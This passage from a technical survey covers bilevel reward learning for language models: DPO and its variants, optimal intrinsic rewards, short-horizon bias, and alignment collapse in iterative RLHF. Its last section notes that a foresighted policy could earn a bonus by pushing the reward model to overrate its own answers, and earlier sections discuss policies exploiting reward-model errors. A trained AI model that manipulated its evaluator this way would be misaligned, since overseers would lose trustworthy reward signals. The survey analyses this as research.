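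Short-sightedness can cause a larger error. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a path that gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and a path that gives nothing now and a reward of 3 later. A demonstrator who looks only at immediate rewards, but is otherwise soft-optimal, takes the first path 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes full foresight infers that the first path's total return is higher by 1. If the analyst knows the immediate rewards, they must conclude that the later reward is 0 instead of 3.

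A good fit does not rule out such errors. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, we can define the reward as r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Then V is zero everywhere, Q equals log π, and the formula returns the same policy. So any demonstrator who follows such a policy, even one who plans badly or acts from habit, is exactly soft-optimal for some reward. A more restricted reward, such as a weighted sum of features, may fail to fit, which would show that the model is wrong. But even at the best fit, the zero gradient guarantees only that the expert and the policy have the same average features.

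### Fitting the policy directly to comparisons

With comparisons the formula removes even more of the work, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, the unknown β log Z cancels:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the judges' choices:

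maximize the average of F = log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

Here w is the answer the judge preferred, l is the one that lost, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In the three-answer example, this recovers the right policy. The best response with β = 0.5 gives C 25.9 times as often as the reference policy does, and A 0.473 times as often. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × (log 25.9 − log 0.473) = 2, which gives C an 88% chance of beating A, the same as under the true rewards.

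DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. The quantity β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) serves as an implicit reward, and any policy that gives every answer some probability is an exact best response to its own implicit reward. Stopping DPO early therefore leaves an exact response to a reward that does not yet fit the judgements, whereas stopping ordinary RLHF early leaves an approximate response to the fitted reward.

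### Bringing back the policy's own answers

DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it has the problem that led Chakraborty and colleagues to PARL: the data may say little about the answers that training makes common. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, apply the formula to the full two-level problem, in which the pairs come from the best response to the candidate reward. The substitution leaves a single problem over the policy's parameters θ:

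maximize the average of F, over pairs that π itself generates and people judge

Its gradient has two parts:

average of ∇F + average of F × (∇ log π(w) + ∇ log π(l))

The first part is the DPO gradient. The second accounts for how changing the policy changes the pairs. The extra term in PARL's hypergradient did the same, but this one needs only first derivatives of log π. Ding and colleagues interpret it as encouraging exploration, since it favours pairs of answers that are as different as possible.

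It also inherits the flaw in PARL's objective, which favours pairs whose outcome is easy to predict. In the three-answer example, a policy that gives A and C half the time each, and almost never B, scores −0.53, higher than the policy trained on the true reward, which scores −0.57. But the first policy's implicit reward puts B far below A, even though B is better than A.

Ding and colleagues got their best results when they gave the extra term a small weight of 0.2 or 0.3. In the version where the model judges its own answers, weights above 0.4 could make training unstable and lower performance.

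That version is for cases where no judge is available. A share λ of the labels follows the preferences that the policy's own implicit reward predicts, and the rest follow the original dataset. With λ = 1, the policy would be predicting its own predictions, and it could maximize F by becoming certain of them, whether or not they were correct. The labels from the dataset have to prevent this.

The main experiments fine-tuned two instruction-following models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion). GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. SAIL mixed in a minority of new data from the sources in the table.

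| Method | Source of new answers | Source of new labels | Win rate, Phi-3 | Win rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL | none | the model | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL | the model | the model | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL | the model | a reward model | 42.3% | 47.2% |

New answers clearly helped. Relabelling old ones helped Phi-3 but hurt Llama-3. In tests on a smaller model, training took 86% longer than DPO when the model labelled its own answers, and 189% longer when a reward model labelled them. However, Ding and colleagues did not use repeated DPO on new pairs as a main baseline, because of the compute it requires. The gains could therefore come from the new answers alone, as could those in the PARL experiments.

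Later work has addressed the mathematics more than this ambiguity. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* gives the first convergence guarantees for SAIL's single-level problem. Under the paper's conditions, the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step for a version with an added KL term. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* accounts for unreliable judges by optimizing for the worst case among judges within a set distance of the assumed one.

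### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Developers usually have both demonstrations and comparisons, but they use them at different stages. They first train the model to imitate demonstrations, and then fit a reward to comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both:

maximize w × (log-likelihood of demonstrations under πₓ) + (log-likelihood of comparisons under x)

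The policy πₓ is the KL-penalized best response to the reward. If w is zero, the policy drops out of the leader's objective, and the problem splits into the two separate steps of ordinary RLHF. If w is positive, the demonstrations couple the two levels, because the reward affects how well the model fits them only through the policy it produces.

Each source can fill gaps in the other. In the three-answer example, comparisons between samples from the reference policy rarely include C, but people writing their own answers might produce it often. Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or low in quality.

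The demonstrations, however, must now fit a formula that contains the model's starting policy π₀. Suppose people write two answers equally often and consider them equally good, but the starting model gives the first ten times as often as the second. With β = 0.5, fitting the formula to the equal frequencies gives the second answer a reward that is higher by 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15. This error comes only from the starting policy, which had no influence on the people who wrote the answers. Comparisons between the two answers would reduce the error, and how much remains depends on the weight w.

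### Choosing a reward for a model that obeys the formula

In these methods the leader looks for a reward that matches the data. A leader that already has an estimate u(y) of the user's utility can instead use the formula to choose which reward to give the follower. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice as a Stackelberg game. The leader can choose any reward between 0 and a bound B, and the follower is a language model that responds according to the formula.

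In their opening example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning text 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning text at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, passing on those values gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and an average utility of 1.23. As in the three-answer example, exaggerating the values helps. Passing on 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral answer's share to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

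The best reward under the bound has a simple form, which follows from differentiating the average utility U with respect to the reward of one answer:

dU/dr(y) = π(y) × (u(y) − U) / β

Raising an answer's reward helps exactly when the answer is better than the policy's current average. The leader should therefore give every such answer the maximum reward B and every worse answer 0. The cut-off between the two groups must equal the resulting policy's average utility. Wang and colleagues prove that exactly one cut-off does so, and find it by bisection on a few samples from the starting model.

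The optimal reward can be the same for answers whose true rewards differ. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5 and a bound of 2, the leader should pass on 0, 2 and 2, which gives an average true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for passing on 0, 1 and 2. C is so rare at the start that the leader does better by treating B as equally good. With a bound of 4, the leader can make C common and should pass on 0, 0 and 4, for an average of 1.94.

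This result depends on the bound B, because without it the leader would make the reward for the best answer as large as possible and the KL penalty would lose its effect. Developers include that penalty partly because a policy far from its starting point may exploit errors in the reward or produce poor text. Wang and colleagues leave the penalty out of the leader's objective and rely on B to limit how far the policy can move. If the leader's objective included the same penalty, passing on the true utilities would already be optimal. Shaping therefore helps only if B is a better safeguard than the penalty, which shaping partly cancels. One argument for this approach is that the cut-off varies by prompt, so shaping can move the policy further where the starting model is more biased.

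The experiments applied the method while models generated text, without changing the models' weights. The follower was one of two existing techniques that use a reward to steer word choice, and the tests used two models of about 8 billion parameters. Shaping raised the average utility, as scored by a reward model, in all six comparisons with the unshaped technique. One of the larger gains was from 2.97 to 3.29. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in 59% to 75% of cases. These figures count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

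The follower in these tests only approximated the formula, because both techniques choose one token at a time using estimates of the final reward. Wang and colleagues also replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve because the theoretical optimum was too sensitive in practice.

### Policies that cannot represent the solution

The formula keeps the assumption that the follower responds exactly, and adds the assumption that the follower's policy π can be any set of probabilities. A network with a finite number of parameters can produce only some of these. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse what DPO does when the network cannot produce the solution. DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, that best predicts the judges' choices. Which reward predicts best depends on how often each pair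 of answers appears in the data.

Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with only one parameter:

probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1

The policy starts at θ = 0, which makes all three answers equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Judges prefer the first answer to the third, and DPO can match this preference only by raising θ. If nearly all comparisons are between these two answers and β = 1, DPO ends at θ = 1. The best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

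The example assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum, so this failure isn't due to scarce data or poor optimization. Ordinary RLHF with an accurate reward model would do better with the same policy, because it maximizes the penalized reward directly. It also cannot lower the average reward, because staying at θ = 0 incurs no penalty.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a fix. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the data. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. To stop them from absorbing everything, the method allows only offsets that would have no effect on the policy gradient at the starting point. In the example, this means the first two answers must have equal offsets. The reward gap between them then depends only on θ, which moves in the right direction whatever the mix of comparisons.

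| Method, with β = 1 | Probability of the best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first against third | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO | 51% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 67% | 2.42 |

AuxDPO falls short of RLHF here because its guarantee holds only for large β, where the policy stays close to its starting point. The table also suggests a defense of DPO, since the reversal happens only with a lopsided set of comparisons. Pairs drawn from this starting policy would be balanced, and DPO would then improve the policy. Gopalan and colleagues assume in their general setup that pairs come from the reference policy. On-policy data may therefore reduce this problem as well, although SAIL relies on the same formula and cannot give a small network more flexibility.

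Gopalan and colleagues tested DPO and AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in some subjects, including law, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6%. AuxDPO beat DPO in every main comparison, but another variant, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one of them.

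Better accuracy alone does not show that limited capacity was the cause, because the offsets also change how training fits individual examples. Tests with most of the network frozen are more informative. As the theory predicts, AuxDPO had a substantial advantage when training could change only the last block of layers or a small add-on to it.

RLHF with a separate reward model keeps the limits of the policy from distorting the reward estimate, but the main experiments did not include this method, so they do not show that it avoids the problem in practice. The reward model is also a finite network. If it cannot express the true reward, fitting it to comparisons produces the same kind of compromise, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

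## The case for modelling the training procedure instead of its optimum

The methods described so far all judge a reward by the policy that maximizes it. Real training returns the policy that one particular algorithm reaches, from one starting point, in a limited number of updates. The leader can instead treat that algorithm as the follower:

choose x to maximize f(x, θ_N(x)), where θ_N(x) is the policy after N updates on reward x, starting from θ₀

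On this view, two rewards with the same best response can differ greatly in value to the designer. In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, the designer values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. Always giving C is the best response whether the rewards are those values or 0, 0 and 2, so a leader who looks only at the optimum has no reason to prefer either. The table gives the average value to the designer after each update when the learner starts from the reference policy and follows the exact policy gradient with a step size of 10.

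| Updates | Trained on 0, 1, 2 | Trained on 0, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

When the reward equals the designer's own values, two updates move almost all the probability to B. Progress then nearly stops because C comes up only about 1% of the time, and the average takes 13 updates to reach 1.98. Setting the reward for B to zero prevents this delay. A designer who has time for five updates should therefore give B zero reward, while one who has time for only two should use the true values.

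### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this choice a general form. They modelled the designer on evolution, which gives animals built-in rewards that they learn from during their lives. The problem consists of an agent with a fixed learning algorithm, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime h.

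optimal reward = the r that maximizes the average of F(h), where h is a lifetime spent learning from r

The score covers everything the agent does while it is still learning, so a reward that leads to an excellent policy too slowly will score lower than one that leads to a decent policy quickly.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps under 3,240 different rewards. The best reward penalized thirst by giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. This reward clearly outperformed every reward that depended only on eating. The size of the penalty also mattered, because rewards that made drinking too attractive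 kept the agent from eating often enough.

The thirst penalty helps because the agent has limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own. A limited agent may need a reward that makes up for what it cannot compute, remember or represent.

Their clearest example is an agent that searches for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learns a model of its surroundings by counting what followed each action, and then plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks. But it can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The designer cares only about worms eaten. The alternative rewards add a bonus for novelty, 1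 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Planner, rewarded for food only | 0.009 |
| Planner, rewarded with 0.147 × food + 0.989 × novelty | 74.5 |
| Planner that tracks which places it has checked | 115.3 |

With the designer's own reward, the planner did far worse than random movement, probably because it kept returning to a place where it had once found a worm. That place stays empty until the agent eats somewhere else. The novelty bonus sends the planner around the corridors and makes up for much of the missing memory.

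In a second experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward at each planning depth. Changing the reward made no difference at depth zero, where the agent acts randomly whatever the reward, or from depth eight, which is enough to reach any worm. In between, it helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. This evidence suggests that changing the reward helps learners of middling ability most, and helps less as they approach the optimum.

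### Differentiating through the learner's updates

Trying every reward works only when there are few to try. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward in small steps instead, but their method worked only for agents that plan with a model. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn by policy gradient.

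They keep the task's own reward, which they call extrinsic, and add a learned intrinsic reward with parameters x. The policy takes one step on the sum:

θ′ = θ + α × ∇θ J(extrinsic + intrinsic)

The leader cares only about the extrinsic return of the new policy. Since x affects this return only through θ′, the chain rule gives

d(extrinsic return)/dx = dθ′/dx × ∇(extrinsic return at θ′)

The old parameters θ and the extrinsic reward do not depend on x, so differentiating the update leaves only the intrinsic part:

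dθ′/dx = α × M

Here M is the mixed second derivative from the implicit formula D = −M H⁻¹. The step size α replaces −H⁻¹, so the leader needs neither the Hessian nor a policy at its optimum. In practice, Zheng and colleagues estimate both factors from the same episode. They sampled that episode from the old policy, so they reweight each action by its new probability divided by its old one.

On 15 Atari games, adding the learned reward improved on a standard learner in every game, and by more than 10% in nine of them. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because its result for each game is the best from 24 combinations of its extra settings, while the standard learner kept its default settings. The tests on five simulated robots are more convincing, since they used the same settings for all five. In these tests the environment gave its reward only every 20 steps, and adding the learned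 reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on one. On three of the five, training on the learned reward alone worked about as well as training on the sum of the two rewards, so the learned reward had captured much of the task.

### Short-horizon bias

A derivative through one update correctly measures how changing the rewards affects the result of that update, but it is the wrong guide for anyone who plans to train for longer. In the three-answer example, for a learner that takes its first step on the true values, the derivative of the resulting average is −0.40 for A's reward, +0.38 for B's and +0.02 for C's. A leader who followed it would raise B's reward, although a learner with five updates does much better when B's reward is zero.

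To look further ahead, the leader must differentiate through more updates, and it must repeat this for every change it makes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied what happens when the leader looks ahead far fewer steps than training will take. Their leader chose a learning rate for ordinary neural network training, but the structure is the same. A low learning rate lowers the loss immediately by reducing the random jitter in the parameters. A high one keeps the jitter but makes progress in directions where the loss slopes gently, and the benefit appears only much later, once the learning rate comes down.

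In their experiments, looking ahead 100 steps still gave learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. They also proved that looking one step ahead can be optimal when the problem has no noise or the loss curves equally in every direction. Short-horizon bias therefore depends on a conflict between early and late gains, and the three-answer example has that conflict even without noise.

One remedy for a short horizon is to estimate the return beyond it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) describe the 2018 method's objective as myopic. Their new leader is trained to maximise the extrinsic return over a whole lifetime, which can include thousands of policy updates. The method still cuts off the derivative after a few updates, but a second network predicts the return from the rest of the lifetime.

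They tested this on small grids with objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. One object could be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the agent had to risk a bad attempt to learn its value. A leader that scored each episode separately counted a bad attempt as a loss, and its reward failed to encourage exploration. With the lifetime objective, the learned reward led a new agent to try the two promising objects in turn and then return to the better one. The lifetime objective helped in three of the four environments where they compared the two. But it depends on the second network's predictions, which would be harder to learn for one long run of a language model than for many short lifetimes on a grid.

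### Treating the whole training run as a random draw

Theory has recently caught up with this view. Training involves many random draws, such as which actions the policy samples. If Z stands for all of them together, a fixed algorithm returns a policy θ(Z). In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, the leader maximizes

Φ(x) = average of f(x, θ(Z)), over training runs Z under reward x

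This objective needs no rule for ties, because the algorithm always returns a policy, even when several are equally good. The paper minimizes a loss, which only reverses the sign. Its follower must also keep a second quantity, such as safety, above a limit, and the leader may adjust how the follower measures that quantity.

The difficulty is differentiating Φ without going back through every update. The solution is to randomize the rewards. Whenever training would use a reward a, which lies between −A and A, the learner receives either +2A or −2A:

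P(+2A) = 1/2 + a / (4A)

With A = 2 and a reward of 1, the learner receives +4 with probability 0.625 and −4 with probability 0.375, which still averages 1. If the reward rises to 1.1, the probability of +4 rises to 0.6375. The learner still receives either +4 or −4, so any training run that was possible before is still possible and ends at the same policy, and the reward now affects only how likely each run is.

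That makes an entire training run resemble a single action in the policy gradient, and the same mathematics applies:

∇Φ = average of [∇ₓf + (f − c) × S]

S is the sum of ∇ₓ log P over every randomized reward in the run, and c is a baseline that reduces noise without changing the average. Suppose a run uses only one reward, with a = 1 and A = 2, and the leader gets 0.6 if the draw is +4 and 0.2 if it is −4. A small increase in the reward raises the chance of +4 by an eighth of that increase, so the derivative of the leader's average result is (0.6 − 0.2) / 8 = 0.05. In the formula, S is 1/5 after +4 and −1/3 after −4. With c = 0, the average is 0.625 × 0.6 × 1/5 − 0.375 × 0.2 × 1/3, which is also 0.05.

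The estimate is unbiased however long the run is, so it has no short-horizon bias. The price is the amount of data. If δ is the target for the follower's shortfall from its optimum and ε is the target for the leader's squared gradient, the number of interactions with the environment grows like

δ⁻⁶ × ε⁻², ignoring logarithmic factors

The exponent 6 comes from three factors of δ⁻². A single run to accuracy δ takes about δ⁻² interactions. A longer run also makes Φ less smooth, so the leader has to take smaller steps, and it adds more terms to S, which makes each estimate noisier. Halving both δ and ε multiplies the bound by 256. If a fixed, short run is enough for the leader, δ can stay the same, and halving ε multiplies the bound by only four. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need fewer interactions.

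Φ also describes a slightly different learner from the one most designers have. Replacing a reward of 1 with +4 or −4 adds a lot of noise, and the leader finds the best reward for a learner that trains with that noise. The proofs require every direction in parameter space to change the policy. Even the three-answer example doesn't meet this requirement, because adding the same number to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, and large networks generally have many such directions. Another requirement is that training can restart from any situation it has visited. This is easy to meet for a language model, which can continue from any partial text.

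### Follower oracles and learned response models

Researchers studying interacting learners have reached a similar position through game theory. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) separate the leader's problem from the followers' with an oracle, a procedure that takes the leader's strategy and returns the followers' response. A query oracle gets information about that strategy only by querying the leader's actions in particular situations. Most training on a reward works this way, since the learner sees only the scores of outputs it has tried. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that with a query oracle, the leader's task becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the followers' adaptation is part of the environment.

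Their version still required followers to reach an equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to the others. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. The oracle may be any learning procedure that fits the query format, including one that stops early or one that learns over repeated play. An optimal solution to the leader's problem is then the best commitment against that procedure, whether or not the followers have finished learning.

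They also prove that a leader who ignores the follower's response can move in the wrong direction. In the two-firm example from the economics of markets, the follower makes 3.5 units if the leader makes 5. If the leader treats 3.5 as fixed, the derivative of its profit is 12 − 3.5 − 2 × 5 = −1.5, so making less appears to raise profit. Once the follower's reaction is included, the derivative is 6 − 5 = +1, so the leader gains by making more.

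Calling the oracle for every leader strategy takes a lot of compute. Both papers therefore train one follower on many leader strategies at once and give it the answers to a few queries as an extra input, so it can respond to a new strategy without further training. Hu and colleagues' extra-input method used much the same shortcut, with mixed results. The follower's quick response is useful only if it resembles what full training would have produced.

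The follower can also be a model fitted to recorded behaviour. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) applies this to a language-model agent whose every step costs money. The leader is a controller that sets a quality target and a subsidy for computing costs. The follower decides how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed a prompt to write and how much to use tools. Wang trained a response model to imitate examples of these decisions, optimized the controller against it, and corrected the result using tests on a real system.

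In the main test of 300 turns, the corrected controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline. The difference in quality was not statistically significant, but 300 turns are too few to rule out a modest loss. The accompanying theorem bounds the leader's loss in the real system by its loss in the model plus 2δ, where δ is the largest error in the leader's predicted value for any strategy. Wang did not estimate δ, and reports that the model's predictions correlated too poorly with real outcomes to assume that δ is small. An optimizer tends to find strategies that the model overrates, so the worst error matters more than the average one. The savings also came after the correction on real data, so they are weak evidence about the response model itself.

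### What a reward fitted to one learner costs

The most direct way to evaluate a reward under this view is to train on it. Running one lifetime for each of the 3,240 rewards in the food-and-water experiment takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lifetimes and several learning rates. That is feasible on a grid, but for a large language model each evaluation could require a full training run. Methods that need less computation give up some accuracy, either by simulating only a few updates or by relying on a model of the follower.

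The chosen reward may also suit only the learner it was chosen for. In the three-answer example, cutting the number of updates from five to two reverses which reward is better. There is some evidence that different language models need different reward models.

Some learned rewards do transfer. Sorg and colleagues trained a two-jointed arm to swing upwards, using learners that divided its positions and speeds into different numbers of bins, from a few to many. Nearly the same reward, the height of the tip minus 0.1, was best regardless of the number of bins. In the 2019 experiments, Zheng and colleagues learned a reward with one type of algorithm and found that it also helped a very different one, Q-learning. The reward also helped agents whose controls they had reversed, where methods that transfer a policy failed. They attribute this to the reward capturing what to achieve rather than how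 to achieve it. But the learners in both studies had similar difficulties, since they had to explore or find a rare success. A reward that compensates for a common weakness should transfer better than one that depends on the length of a particular run.

A reward tailored to a learner's limits is also a poor record of what the designer values. The rewards 0, 0 and 2 train the five-update learner well, but they don't rank B above A. The designer therefore has to record the true values separately and choose the training reward again whenever the model, the algorithm or the budget changes.

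## The case for making the policy the leader

In iterative RLHF, developers keep refitting the reward model on judgements of the policy's latest answers, so the reward model also responds to the policy. Some researchers therefore reverse the roles used in PARL, making the policy the leader and the reward model the follower.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan credit the idea of making the policy the leader to Makar-Limanov and colleagues, whose 2024 method, STA-RLHF, uses a nested gradient algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues go further by deriving a formula for the policy's effect on the reward model.

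One argument for making the policy the leader is that the reward model can finish responding before the policy moves again, which is when a leader-follower model is most accurate. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this is roughly true if developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. Another argument is that each retraining of the reward model changes the policy's objective, and the change depends on the answers the policy has been giving. Standard training ignores this and treats the current reward model as permanent.

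### The two parts of the gradient

Write θ for the policy's parameters and x for the reward model's, as before. The problem is now

choose θ to maximize F(θ) = J(θ, x\*(θ)), where x\*(θ) minimizes L(θ, x)

J is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's average error on answers from the policy. Since θ affects J both directly and through the reward model, the gradient has two parts:

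dF/dθ = ∇θ J + (dx\*/dθ) × ∇ₓ J

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward model held fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the parameter-steering gradient. It measures how changing the policy's answers would affect the retrained reward model, and how much that would raise or lower the policy's score. Implicit differentiation gives dx\*/dθ, as it did for PARL, but the Hessian H is now the second derivative of the reward model's loss.

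The steering part can be written as a bonus for individual answers. Let ℓ(y) be the reward model's error on answer y. If y becomes slightly more common in the data, the fitted parameters shift in proportion to

I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ₓ ℓ(y)

which statisticians call an influence function. Let g be the average of ∇ₓ r over the policy's answers. The total gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient for the effective reward

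r(y) + g · I(y)

An answer's effective reward is its current score plus the amount the policy's average score would rise if the reward model were trained a little more on that answer.

If people rate answers directly and the reward model minimizes half the squared error, the bonus becomes

g · I(y) = (U(y) − r(y)) × k(y), where k(y) = g · H⁻¹ ∇ₓ r(y)

Here U(y) is the true utility of answer y. The factor k(y) is positive if raising the score of y would raise the policy's average score, and negative if it would lower that average.

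### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for what can happen when training leaves out the steering part. A one-dimensional version of their linear example shows the process. Suppose the policy outputs a single number y, with true utility

U(y) = 10 × exp(−0.3 × (y − 2)²)

This peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model can represent only straight lines through the origin, r(y) = wy. The policy maximizes r(y) − 0.1y², where 0.1y² stands in for the KL penalty, so its best output for a given w is 5w.

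The process starts with w = 0.2 and y = 1. The reward model scores this output at 0.2, but the output's true utility is 7.4, so retraining raises w and the policy increases y. True utility peaks at y = 2, but there w is 0.4 and the score is only 0.8, so retraining raises w again and the policy moves past the peak. If w changes in small steps, the process ends at y = 3.96, where the true utility is 3.14.

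The reward model's score at that point is also 3.14, so further retraining changes nothing. The score is right for the policy's output, but its slope is wrong, because the reward model rates a slightly larger output as better although true utility is falling steeply. The usual part of the gradient is zero because the slope of the score balances the slope of the cost. The steering part is −4.5, which would send the policy back towards the peak. A leader that took retraining into account would choose y = 1.94, with a utility of 9.99.

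Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for linear reward models in many dimensions. If the policy always responds fully to the current reward model, retraining can change the length of the reward model's weight vector but not its direction. The policy therefore stays on the line where it started and ends up past the best point on that line.

They generally describe collapse as a cycle in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and has moved on to other overrated answers by the time retraining corrects those scores. The one-dimensional example shows that collapse can also happen when the reward model underrates every output the policy gives along the way. In both cases, the reward model's scores are wrong for answers just outside its data.

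### Putting the steering term back

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering bonus to the reward. Inverting the Hessian of a large reward model is not feasible, so they replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace g, the gradient averaged over all of the policy's answers, with the gradient for the answer in question. For squared error, the bonus is then

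(U(y) − r(y)) × |∇ₓ r(y)|²

The bonus lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones, but it requires the true utility, which a developer does not have. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the latest change in the reward model's predictions. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the score was probably too high.

The first main test used ten-dimensional outputs, a true utility with a single sharp peak, and a reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the reward model trained on the 50 most recent outputs. The standard policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true utility ended close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

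Simpler changes also prevented the collapse. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated it, even without FPO. Keeping all past data instead of only the latest 50 outputs also let the standard policy approach the peak, although keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. These results suggest that the steering term matters most when the reward model is too small for the task or is trained only on recent data.

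The derivation also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition at 81 points during the run and found that it failed at all of them. Replacing the Hessian with the identity nevertheless had little effect on the correction's direction, and the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.956.

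### The test on a language model

The second test trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. With FPO, the scores included its correction. The reward model was a smaller network, and training changed only its last layer. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers.

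| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with oracle against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The lookahead result is more relevant to practice, but it is weak. Almost half of the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test doesn't account for differences between training runs.

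The larger gain depends on an unusual oracle. Instead of human judgement, Gauthier and colleagues used a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the model the policy started from, and scored each answer by the probability this copy assigned to the text. The correction therefore favoured answers that were likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty does. The paper does not compare the trained models with the untrained one, so the gain might come partly from staying closer to the starting model. It might also come from declining to answer. In half of the ten sample questions printed in the paper, the model trained with the oracle declined or said it had no information, including on a question whose answer was the United Arab Emirates. The judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods, which favours a model that declines.

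Training only the last layer makes the reward model's loss convex, which brings the test closer to the theory than a normal reward model would. But the reward model received only about 125 small updates in the whole run, so it was far from the fully retrained follower in the derivation.

### Whether foresight corrects errors or exploits them

Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that accounts for the steering term as "naturally self-correcting" because it discounts answers that the reward model overrates. But they also note that answers receive a bonus if they push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward. Whether an answer is discounted or receives a bonus depends on k(y).

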